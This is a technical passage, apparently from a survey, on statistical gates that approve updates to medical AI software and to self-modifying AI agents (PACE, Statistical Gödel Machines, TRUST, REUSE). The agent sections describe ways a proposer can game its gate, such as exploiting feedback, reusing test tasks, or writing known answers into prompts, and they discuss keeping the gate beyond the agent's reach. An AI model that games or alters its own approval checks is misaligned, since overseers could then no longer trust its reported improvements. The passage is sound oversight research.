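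A gate can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that it should have rejected. At a rate of 5%, a gate that accepts 100 updates may wrongly accept about five. Controlling this rate lets good updates pass more easily but gives a weaker guarantee. Patients would be exposed to each of those five bad versions until a later version replaced it.

### Small losses that add up

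Many gates for medical products use *non-inferiority testing*, which assumes that the candidate is worse than a reference by more than the non-inferiority margin until the data show otherwise. A test for a significant difference instead assumes no difference until the data show one, so a harmful change can pass because the test set was too small to detect it. China's regulator uses a difference test to classify updates. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it treats retraining on new data as a minor change that needs no new submission, unless performance differs significantly from the last registered version.

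A device with two measures of performance needs a rule for trade-offs between them. Feng and colleagues express theirs as an *acceptability graph*. Each possible model is a point, and an arrow runs from model f to model f′ if replacing f with f′ is acceptable. With endpoints m₁, …, m_K, such as sensitivity and specificity, and a margin ε, the arrow exists if

- m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every endpoint k, and
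- m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one endpoint k.

The new model may lose a little on one endpoint if it gains on another, but two acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose ContaCT's manufacturer makes a series of changes with ε = 0.05. Each change loses 0.025 on one endpoint and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the endpoint that loses alternates. After every two changes, the model has lost another 0.0125 on both endpoints.

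| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 89% | – | – |
| After 1 update | 84.5% | 90.25% | Yes | Yes |
| After 2 updates | 85.75% | 87.75% | Yes | No |
| After 4 updates | 84.5% | 86.5% | Yes | No |
| After 8 updates | 82% | 84% | Yes | No |

Over eight updates, each endpoint falls by 0.025 four times and rises by 0.0125 four times, so both end up 0.05 lower. Among 1,000 patients with a blockage and 1,000 without, the updated software then misses 50 more blockages and raises 50 more false alarms than the original.

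This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the one before. Every decision in the table is correct by the rule, so bio-creep can occur even with unlimited test data and a false acceptance rate of zero. The cause is the choice of reference. The problem is worse for software than for drugs, because a manufacturer can release new versions quickly and can use the results so far to design the next one.

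### Six gates

Feng and colleagues compare six gates, which they call approval policies. At each time step, the developer proposes a new model and a batch of patient data arrives. The gate tests each model for a limited number of steps, using only data collected after the model was proposed, because the developer may have trained it on any earlier data.

- *Blind* approves every candidate.
- *Reset* tests each candidate against the most recently approved version, at the 5% level.
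- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the original version, at the 5% level.
- *BAC* tests each candidate against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- *BABR* makes the same comparisons but allows more errors when the device is improving.
- *Fixed* keeps the original version forever.

BAC stands for *bad approval count*. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so bio-creep counts as an error. The BAC gate keeps the expected number of bad approvals in the most recent W time steps at or below a limit, which is 0.2 in the simulations. The probability of at least one bad approval, called the family-wise error rate, is never larger than the expected number, so the gate also keeps this rate at or below 20% within that window.

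The gate compares the candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. The extra comparisons need no correction, because a bad candidate can be approved only if it passes the first test that it ought to fail, and the probability of that is at most the level given to that candidate. The gate then only has to keep the sum of these levels within the window at or below 0.2. If 15 candidates share this equally, each gets about 1.3%, roughly a quarter of the level that Reset uses.

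If none of the tests errs, the version in use is never more than 0.05 below the best earlier approved version on either endpoint. An auditor could rerun the comparisons on current data if the manufacturer had kept a working copy of every approved version. The auditor would also need a record of the proposal date and level of every candidate, including rejected ones, because they use up the budget too.

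The window W determines how long a test counts against the budget of 0.2. With W = 15, a candidate's share becomes available again once its test is more than 15 steps old, so the guarantee allows up to about 2.7 expected bad approvals over 200 steps. If W is infinite, the gate never gets back any of the budget it uses, so it gradually loses the power to approve good updates, a problem known as *alpha-death*. A window of one step avoids this but allows errors to accumulate. Feng and colleagues recommend a window between these extremes, so the BAC gate has no fixed limit on errors over the device's whole life.

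BABR stands for *bad approval and benchmark ratios*. A *benchmark* is an approved version that has also passed a test showing that it is better than the previous benchmark, with no margin. Within each window, the gate limits two ratios:

- expected bad approvals / expected value of (1 + new benchmarks)
- expected bad benchmarks / expected value of (1 + new benchmarks)

Both limits are 0.2 in the simulations, so two new benchmarks in a window would raise the allowance from 0.2 to 0.6 expected bad approvals. The first ratio resembles a false discovery rate, but it divides by benchmarks instead of approvals. If it divided by approvals, a developer could inflate the denominator by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. The allowance suits a regulator who wants improvement on average and can tolerate an occasional drop in performance.

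### What happened in the simulations

All the simulations use a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity, and W = 15 for BAC and BABR. There were 50 runs of each. In four of them, the patient population stays the same:

- *Gradual decline* (200 steps): the developer proposes the alternating changes described above. Each step brings at least 200 new patients.
- *Rise and fall* (100 steps): proposals improve for 15 steps, then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Each step brings 200 new patients.
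- *More training data* (40 steps): the developer retrains the same type of model on a growing dataset, so most proposals are good but the gains shrink.
- *Large improvements* (20 steps): each proposal is four percentage points better on both endpoints than the version in use. Each step brings 650 new patients.

The results come from the preprint *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). The first number in each cell is the number of bad approvals in the worst window, and the second is the average sensitivity over the run.

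| Gate | Gradual decline | Rise and fall | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 15.00; 76.2% | 3.84; 92.2% | 0; 79.0% |
| Reset | 1.18; 76.1% | 0.02; 79.1% | 0.08; 84.0% | 0; 77.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06; 78.1% | 6.30; 76.6% | 0.10; 84.5% | 0; 77.9% |
| BAC | 0; 78.4% | 0; 78.7% | 0.02; 82.5% | 0; 75.3% |
| BABR | 0; 78.4% | 0; 78.7% | 0.04; 82.5% | 0; 75.7% |
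| Fixed | 0; 78.8% | 0; 69.7% | 0; 57.4% | 0; 68.2% |

Under gradual decline, Reset approved about nine changes per run, and both endpoints ended about seven percentage points below the original. Both of Reset's ratios reached 0.54. BAC and BABR approved about one change on average, which fits the ContaCT example, where the first update is acceptable and the second is not.

Baseline did well under gradual decline because the original was the best version. In the rise-and-fall simulation, Baseline had the same weakness as a floor ρ₋ that stays at the initial policy's level, and approved about 42 changes, many of which made the software worse. Reset made almost no errors there because it compared each candidate with a version that was already good. Each of these simple gates therefore works only for certain patterns of proposals, and a regulator can't know in advance which pattern a manufacturer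 will follow.

BAC and BABR kept errors low in all four simulations. BABR's bad approval ratio never exceeded 0.025, and its bad benchmark ratio was zero. With 50 runs, a count of 0.02 means a single bad approval, so these figures are too coarse to rank the two gates. They are well under the limit of 0.2, which suggests that both gates are more cautious than they need to be.

This caution delays improvements. When the developer retrained on more data, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 95.2%, almost the same as Blind's 95.8%, but its average over the run was nearly ten percentage points lower. A gate that misses a small improvement can approve the accumulated improvement later, once it is large enough to detect. The simulation with large improvements was meant to prevent this by having each proposal build on the version in use. In the paper's text, the final versions under BABR and Reset differ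 by 4% on average, but in the preprint's table both are at 80.2%. By the table's figures, BABR's only disadvantage was again delay.

In a fifth simulation, every candidate was worse on average than the version in use, and both versions' performance rose and fell in waves. When the waves were aligned, the BAC gate still made almost no errors. When they were half a cycle apart, a bad candidate sometimes looked better for a while, and the gate approved about 0.8 changes per run. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the locked original.

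### What the guarantees assume

BAC and BABR need the population to stay roughly constant, or at least the same updates to remain acceptable in it. If a candidate is better in winter and worse in summer, it isn't clear what counts as a bad approval. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking the performance of all earlier proposals and checking that their ranking stays stable.

The new data must also represent the patients on whom the device is used and include correct diagnoses in time for the test. This can be hard. For example, the trial of GRAIL's blood test for cancer counts a prediction as correct if a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, so monthly updates would always have to be tested on old cases. Doctors may also disagree about a diagnosis, and the blood test result may affect which patients they examine. Feng and colleagues limit their analysis to software whose predictions don't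 change the outcome being predicted, which excludes software that recommends treatment.

Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that, even when the assumptions hold, no automatic gate of this kind can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"* (2021), they agree with two sets of critics that the method needs substantial extensions before anyone can say whether it is safe to deploy.

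### Testing many updates on the same data

Labeled medical data are expensive, so a manufacturer may want to use one test set for many updates. As with Daedalus2, earlier results can then influence later candidates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploited this by repeatedly changing the model in the same direction as the last change to pass the gate. The test set had 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were bad.

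A gate that tested each change at the 10% level approved at least one bad change in 75% of runs. By the end it had concluded that the model's AUC was at least 0.02 higher, when in fact it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one.)

To prevent this, the gate reports only whether it approved each change, not its scores. After t decisions there are at most 2ᵗ possible histories, so the developer could propose at most 2ᵗ different candidates next. Over 15 updates, that adds up to at most 32,767 possible tests. A correction that covers all of them controls the family-wise error rate however the developer reacts to the results, but it is very strict.

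Feng and colleagues make the correction less strict by *recycling* alpha: when the gate approves a change, the error probability assigned to that test passes to later tests. Their best method also requires the developer to describe in advance how they would update the model without seeing the test results. The closer the real updates stay to this plan, the smaller the correction. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, most of them good, the simple correction approved two updates on average, recycling alone 4.5, and the method with a plan 5.5. All three methods kept the family-wise error rate at or below 10% in the simulation with the exploitative developer. They still assume that the test set represents current patients, which becomes less likely the longer a manufacturer reuses it.

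### When the patients change

A locked model isn't safe either, because its performance can decline as hospitals' patients and practices change. Two later papers limit the average loss over time instead of the number of bad approvals.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows the software to abstain and refer a patient to a doctor, for a fixed penalty. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to blind approval, including one that always abstains. After each batch of data, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to one, so strategies that perform badly soon lose influence. The parameter λ controls how fast the weights change.

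The method guarantees that the expected average loss stays at or below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin, whatever the developer proposes and however the population changes within a stated bound. This is partly a worst-case guarantee, with an uncertainty set that contains all sufficiently gradual changes. The user has to choose the bound in advance, and past data can't prove that future changes will stay within it. The margin can also be large. In Feng's simulations it was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining, so the method could have done noticeably worse than a system that always referred patients to a doctor and still met the guarantee.

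The method did much better than that in practice. Feng tested it on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, with quarterly updates to a model that predicted deaths in hospital. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, which equaled the loss assigned to abstaining. The method kept the average loss near 0.08. Blind approval did slightly better, at 0.075, because the population changed slowly and retraining usually helped, but blind approval has no guarantee.

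*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that leaves the original model in place and continually adjusts its predictions. A small logistic regression computes a corrected probability from the model's risk score, and sometimes also from other variables or the score of a retrained model. The method uses Bayes' rule to update the regression's coefficients after each patient's outcome is known.

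The method is Bayesian, but its guarantee is not a posterior guarantee. Feng and colleagues prove a limit on *Type I regret*, the average increase in loss compared with keeping the original model locked. The limit holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary, and doesn't require the prior to be right. The prior only determines how far and how fast the predictions can move away from the original. A prior concentrated on the original model gives a tighter limit but slower improvement. For d coefficients and T patients, the limit is proportional to

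(d / T) × log(1 + T / d)

It shrinks as patients accumulate and grows with the number of coefficients, so it says little about a correction that uses many variables.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020. They used a prior that limited the regret to 5% of the original model's estimated loss. The locked model had an average AUC of 0.904, and combining it with a regularly retrained model raised this to 0.924. The retrained model alone had an equally good AUC, but its probabilities were less accurate and it had no guarantee.

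The guarantee limits only the average loss, so the model can still perform badly for a period. If the average loss over 500 patients is allowed to rise by 5%, the loss can double for 25 of them and stay the same for the rest. In some simulations, the adjusted model did worse than the original for a short time, either early on or after a bad retraining. The guarantee covers each group of patients only if the hospital runs a separate correction for each group. The method also depends on correct diagnoses, which become harder to obtain once doctors act on the predictions.

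When both the model and the test data change between versions, a higher score may reflect a better model or just easier patients. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the FDA, separately measures how much the new model improves on current data, how much of the change in performance comes from the data, and how much earlier ability the model keeps. In its simulations, models learned and retained knowledge steadily when the population changed gradually, but after rapid changes they had to give up some of one to gain more of the other. A gate that tests only on current patients would not detect the loss of earlier ability, which matters if patients like the earlier ones return.

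## Gates for AI systems that modify themselves

Some AI agents propose their own updates. Most keep the underlying language model fixed and change the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and code that determine how the model works through a task. A *proposer*, usually also a language model, uses recent results to suggest a change, and a gate decides whether to keep it. A single run can include hundreds of these decisions.

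In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so today's self-modifying agents rely on tests. The usual greedy rule is to run the modified agent on a small set of tasks and keep it if the score goes up.

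ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, tested this rule on small language models solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a proposer suggested one edit to the model's prompt, and the greedy gate tested it on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the gate adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve accuracy on fresh problems. The most fragile model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

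Like updates to medical software, a series of self-proposed updates has no fixed end, but each proposal depends more closely on earlier test results. A self-improving agent routinely uses feedback from the gate to choose its next update. The simulated developer exploited the same kind of feedback by repeatedly changing a medical model in whatever direction had last passed.

### Testing by betting

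An ordinary test fixes the number of observations in advance. If the gate instead checks the p-value after every result and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline will eventually pass. Developers have a strong reason to make an automated loop check early, because every extra evaluation costs money. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate at or below α however often the gate checks the results and whenever it stops.

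Such tests use *e-values*. An e-value is a number computed from the data. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is unsafe, which here means no better than the baseline. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the candidate is better.

One way to build an e-value is to bet, as ZayxShawn's gate does. It runs the candidate and the baseline on the same tasks and ignores those that both solve or both fail. If the candidate is no better, it wins each remaining task with probability at most one half. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate on each remaining task, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

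Suppose the candidate wins two tasks, loses one and then wins eight in a row. The wealth after each task is 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.8, 19.2 and 28.8, and the gate accepts the candidate after the eleventh task.

A candidate exactly as good as the baseline shows why this limits errors. Each bet is as likely to multiply the wealth by 1.5 as by 0.5, so the average wealth stays at 1, and no stopping rule can raise it. If a share P of such candidates reached 20, they would contribute at least 20P to the average. Because the average is 1, P can be at most 1/20, a result known as *Ville's inequality*.

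A gate that can stop at any time needs stronger evidence than a test with a fixed number of tasks. With nine wins and two losses, a sign test planned for exactly eleven tasks gives a p-value of 0.033 and accepts the candidate, whereas the betting gate has a wealth of only 9.6 and must continue. With bets of one half, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which it and the baseline differ, so a candidate that wins 60% will usually fail even though it is better than the baseline. A gate with smaller bets can detect smaller advantages, though more slowly. A gate can also split its wealth among several bet sizes, because an average of e-values is itself an e-value.

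In a second experiment, ZayxShawn gave the models one harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. In every run, the betting gate adopted that change and no others. For the larger model, accuracy rose by an average of 74 percentage points under the betting gate and 54 under the greedy rule, which sometimes also adopted harmful edits. The betting gate also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule, at least for the smaller model. These averages come from five runs, and ZayxShawn attributes the difference in means partly to chance.

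This gate's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so the family-wise error rate can grow over a long run, just as it does with separate 5% tests.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and sets one error budget, δ, for the whole series of tests. This account follows the heavily revised version of September 2026.

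Let μₖ be the true gain of the candidate in test k, its average score minus that of the baseline at that point. A candidate is unsafe if μₖ ≤ 0, so accepting a change that makes no difference also counts as an error. As in alpha-spending, the gate sets a level αₖ before test k, and all the levels together must not exceed δ. The test must also satisfy

P(gate accepts candidate k | everything that happened before) ≤ αₖ, whenever μₖ ≤ 0.

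The theorem states that the probability of even one false acceptance, over an unlimited number of tests, is then at most δ. The proof takes two lines:

- P(false acceptance in test k) = E[1{μₖ ≤ 0} × P(gate accepts candidate k | history)] ≤ E[αₖ]
- P(false acceptance in any test) ≤ Σ E[αₖ] = E[Σ αₖ] ≤ δ

Here 1{μₖ ≤ 0} equals 1 if the candidate is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The history before the test includes the choice of candidate, so this value is already fixed, though unknown. The second line is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The tests need not be independent, and the proposer may use every earlier result. The condition on each test is hard to meet because it usually requires fresh data drawn after the candidate is final.

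The gate allows no margin for losses, so every accepted update is a real improvement if no test errs. Bio-creep can therefore occur only if the gate falsely accepts an update.

The schedule αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)] works for an endless series. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the levels are added, and the first K levels sum to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always below δ. The levels fall more slowly than under the halving schedule in the previous section.

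The table shows the consequences for δ = 0.05. The last two columns give the chance that a gate limited to 512 comparisons accepts a candidate with a small real gain, one that wins 55% of its comparisons.

| Test | Level | Wealth needed to accept | Chance of accepting, Wu and colleagues' test | Chance of accepting, best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test at 5% | 5% | 20 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
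| First in the series | 2.5% | 40 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.83% | 120 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 2,200 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.003% | 32,800 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the weakness comes from the test itself, which always bets a fifth of its wealth, slightly too much for so small a gain. But by the tenth test even an ideal test would miss this candidate about 85% of the time, so the gate can only recover its power by collecting more data. (Whether such a gate must eventually stop accepting updates is a question for the section on certified regions.)

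The count k includes every test the gate starts, whether or not the gate accepts the candidate, and restarting the system must not reset the count. The agent must also be unable to change the gate, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. Wu and colleagues call these parts the protected verification layer. Their guarantee therefore covers self-modification outside this layer, and a change to the gate would need a separate argument.

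### What the error budget buys

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a small problem with known answers. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals (Simpson's rule), and an update changes the number of intervals. Performance is the share of the 36 areas that the program estimates to within a set tolerance. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and each round began with a screening that compared the candidate with the baseline on eight randomly drawn tasks. One gate adopted every candidate that did better in the screening. The others put those candidates through a betting test on up to 1,024 fresh draws, either at the 5% level each time or at the decreasing levels above.

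In a second set of simulations, each candidate's true gain was random. In the versions shown here, 25% of the candidates had a "strong" gain (0.25 or 0.10, depending on the version), 20% had a gain of 0.05, 30% had no effect, and 25% made the system worse by 0.10.

| Simulation | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final performance | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas under curves | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
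| | 5% per test | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| | Shared budget | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Random gains, strong gain 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| | Shared budget | 0.15% | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| Random gains, strong gain 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.12 | 6,524 |
| | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0.03 | 6,737 |

The first simulation is good evidence for confirming a result before acting on it. Without confirmation, three quarters of the runs adopted a change that made the program worse. The shared budget produced no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%, but it required 8.9 times as many comparisons. The simulation gives no reason to prefer the shared budget to separate 5% tests, which did just as well with slightly less data. With a stricter tolerance, screening alone also made no errors, so confirmation only added comparisons.

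In the simulations with random gains, the shared budget reduced errors from about one run in 25 to about one in 600, but it ended with lower performance in every version. When the strong gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 real improvements per run, about a quarter of the 1.30 that the 5% tests accepted. Almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. The 5% tests adopted a harmful change in at most one of 2,000 runs in each version, so the shared budget added very little protection against harmful changes. A developer who mainly fears such changes could reasonably choose a different definition of error.

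Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training a real system, an image classifier for the 100 categories of the ImageNet-100 dataset. In each round they trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, chose the one that did best on development images, and tested it against the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The number of draws was fixed, so they used an exact binomial test instead of betting.

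The first candidate was right where the current model was wrong in 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened in 954, so the gate accepted it at the 2.5% level. On images reserved for a final check, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate scored 0.4 points higher than the first on the development images, but it was right where the first was wrong in only 401 draws, and the reverse happened in 405, so the gate kept the first. The two candidates performed almost equally in the final check. The run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two tests are too few to estimate its error rate, and an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

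The revision also stops counting several results from the original version as certified improvements. In an image task (CIFAR-10) and a simulated moon landing, charts had labeled changes as accepted although the lower bounds shown were below zero. In another image task (CIFAR-100), a reported gain of 5.5 points came from a comparison with a different baseline, and the matched comparison gives 1.5. Wu and colleagues also downgrade an earlier 40-round ImageNet-100 run to exploratory evidence, because anyone confirming its acceptances, including an outside auditor, would need the original paired results and a record of the test used.

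### Controlling the share of bad updates

A gate designed to avoid even one false acceptance may reject most improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that instead limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that perform at least ε worse than the version they replace. This rate is a false discovery rate with ε as the non-inferiority margin.

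TRUST starts with a budget q for this rate. If the gate has accepted R updates so far and spends an amount c of the budget on the next test, the level of that test is

α = c × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum.

Each acceptance therefore makes later tests easier to pass. Dividing q = 0.30 evenly over 30 rounds gives 0.01 per round. The test level is then 1% before any acceptance and 5% after four, whereas Wu and colleagues' schedule only gets stricter.

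The guarantee follows from a calculation. An unacceptable candidate passes a test at level α with probability at most α. If it passes, it is one of at least R + 1 accepted updates, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share that are unacceptable. Its expected contribution is therefore at most α/(R + 1), which is no more than the amount c that the gate allocated. Over the whole run, these expected contributions add up to at most q.

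TRUST also lets a language model decide how much of the budget to give each candidate, based on how promising the candidate looks. Poor judgment wastes some of the budget, but the guarantee still holds because the gate sets the level before the test begins.

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models and five runs for each combination. They set q to 0.30 and ε to 0.10. They counted an accepted update as an error if it failed to improve the agent on held-out tasks, which is a stricter standard than TRUST's guarantee. The table averages their results over the six combinations.

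| Gate | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent | Final gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, two versions | 0% | 0 and 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

TRUST differs greatly from the greedy gate. Its comparison with PACE is less clear, because TRUST's false acceptances appear to come from two of its 30 runs and PACE's from one. TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations, but often by only one or two points.

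The near-total failure of Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine shows that an error budget can leave little room for useful updates when test data are scarce. The comparison favors TRUST, though, because the Statistical Gödel Machine requires evidence that a candidate is better than the baseline, while TRUST only requires evidence that it is less than ten points worse. Even so, TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements that its proposer found.

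The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the share of accepted updates that lose ten points or more to at most 30% on average. An agent could lose nine points at every update, an extreme form of bio-creep, and still satisfy it. In the experiments, however, the average worst decline under TRUST was at most 0.27 points in any combination.

### When the proposer has already seen the test

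TRUST draws its test tasks from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, and the proposer receives feedback on them. The pools in the experiments were small, with 200 examples for validation, so a gate soon has to reuse tasks. A candidate may then pass because its proposer designed it around those tasks. In that case a betting gate's bet is no longer fair, because its e-value no longer has an expected value of at most 1.

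Gao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that previously used tasks make an unacceptable candidate look better by no more than a fixed amount, β, and they make the bets correspondingly harder to win. The correction is larger when the gate has used more of the remaining tasks before. They measure β on a scale that halves score differences, so their setting of 0.01 stands for two percentage points. In effect, they assume that a candidate that is truly ten points worse will still look at least eight points worse, on average, on the tasks its proposer has learned from.

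The procedure doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds. A proposer that wrote the answers to known tasks into the prompt could gain far more than two points on them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully model reuse and offer no way to estimate β from data. They tried several values of β in one of the six combinations. Without a correction, 23% of accepted updates failed to improve the agent, and with β = 0.03 none failed. The final gain was highest at β = 0.01, but only slightly higher than with no correction. This suggests that the correction is useful, but the right value probably depends on how much the proposer learns from each test. An auditor could check the assumption by testing candidates on fresh tasks and comparing the results with those from the pool.

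In an experiment reported in *Masked Erosion* (2026), a gate counted repeated runs of the same task with new random seeds as separate evidence. If it had counted each distinct task only once, four of its ten acceptances would have been rejections.

In their image experiment, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying accuracy only on a fixed pool of images. Each test draws images at random from the pool after the candidate is final, so the test is valid even if the proposer knows earlier results for every image in the pool. The certificate does not extend to new images, because a model that had only memorized the pool would also pass.

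Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, replace the assumption about bias with a restriction on feedback. Their method, REUSE, shows the proposer only which candidate, if any, was accepted, not the scores or failed tasks. The proposer can use separate development data freely.

Like the method for reusing medical test data in the previous section, REUSE divides its error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. For any given sequence, the next candidates would be the same whatever the test set contained, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE also allows several candidates per round and groups the sequences by their number of acceptances. If K is the number of candidates per round and p the number of updates accepted before round t, each comparison in round t gets the level

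α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. The first two factors divide the budget among rounds and numbers of acceptances, as in the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)]. The last two count the possible sequences and the K candidates in the current round. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance in the whole run is then at most α.

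With eight candidates per round and three acceptances before round 100, there are about 80 million possible sequences, and for α = 0.05 each comparison gets a significance level of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Such a small level requires less data than one might expect, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the level's reciprocal. If the candidate and the baseline differ on 10% of tasks, Sun and colleagues' formula implies that a test set of 10,000 tasks can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and 2.7 points in round 100. With 2,000 tasks, the figures are 2.7 and 6.0 points.

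Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on an agent that builds a program to classify forest types. In each of 200 rounds, a language model suggested up to eight changes, and every gate used the same test set throughout. The results below are for 2,000 test cases and 30 runs, with true performance estimated on 50,000 other cases.

| Gate | Updates accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain, percentage points |
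|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 |
| Every candidate tested at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 5% divided by 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

REUSE reached the same performance as the greedy gate with a quarter of the updates and no false acceptances. With 10,000 test cases, the greedy gate still made 71 false acceptances but gained about seven points, as did the other three gates, so most bad updates here did little lasting damage.

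The gate that divided 5% by 1,600 also made no false acceptances, although its guarantee does not cover reuse, so the experiment does not show that counting decision sequences was necessary. REUSE's large lead over that gate is hard to attribute to the tests, because from about the tenth round on, REUSE's formula for eight candidates gives stricter levels than that gate uses. The lead may come partly from how the proposers used their development data.

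Where an agent's tasks can be simulated, a gate can avoid reusing data. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) study agents that run statistical tests, for example to decide whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. Their gate tests every proposed version on newly simulated datasets in which the correct answer is known to be "not equivalent". It accepts the version only if an upper bound on its rate of wrong approvals is low enough in every simulated scenario, and a decreasing schedule limits the total risk over all updates. In their two examples, error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without the gate and stayed at or below 4.5% with it, against a target of 5%. The guarantee is partly frequentist and partly worst-case because the list of scenarios serves as an uncertainty set, but real studies may fall outside that set.

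### Updates that fix one thing and break another

A proposer that works from an agent's failures tends to produce changes that fix those failures but sometimes harm tasks the agent used to handle well. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that replayed old cases before accepting an edit. Of the 383 edits it rejected after replay, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but made protected behavior worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The replay covered at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other conflicts. Performance still declined as individually approved edits accumulated.

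Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this concern into a rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. They first published the rule under the name Safe Harness. Their gate separately measures the gain on tasks the agent was failing and the average change, in either direction, on tasks it was solving. It then counts all the permitted change on solved tasks as a loss. If the agent solves 80% of its tasks and the gate permits an average change of five points on them, the possible loss is four points overall. The gain on failed tasks must exceed that loss plus an allowance for measurement error.

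With the same five-point limit and a two-point allowance for error, this caution prevents the gate from approving any update once the agent solves about 93% of its tasks, because the remaining failures leave too little room for improvement. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can approve updates above that level if it uses evidence about each candidate's actual losses. Near a perfect score, however, the gains shrink, and verifying them takes more and more data.

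An update can also change the tasks the agent is later judged on, for example by changing what it attempts or what data it collects. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes an architecture called SEA whose gate for harness edits builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The gate lowers its estimate of each gain by an amount that depends on how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards. Each decision produces a record of the error budget used, which an auditor could inspect. Sengupta states that the individual statistical methods are sound but that nobody has proved their combination safe when the agent generates its own data. The experiments don't settle this, because Sengupta left the gate out of the live software-engineering runs to save time.

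## Replacing a nuclear protection system: posterior guarantees and wrong priors

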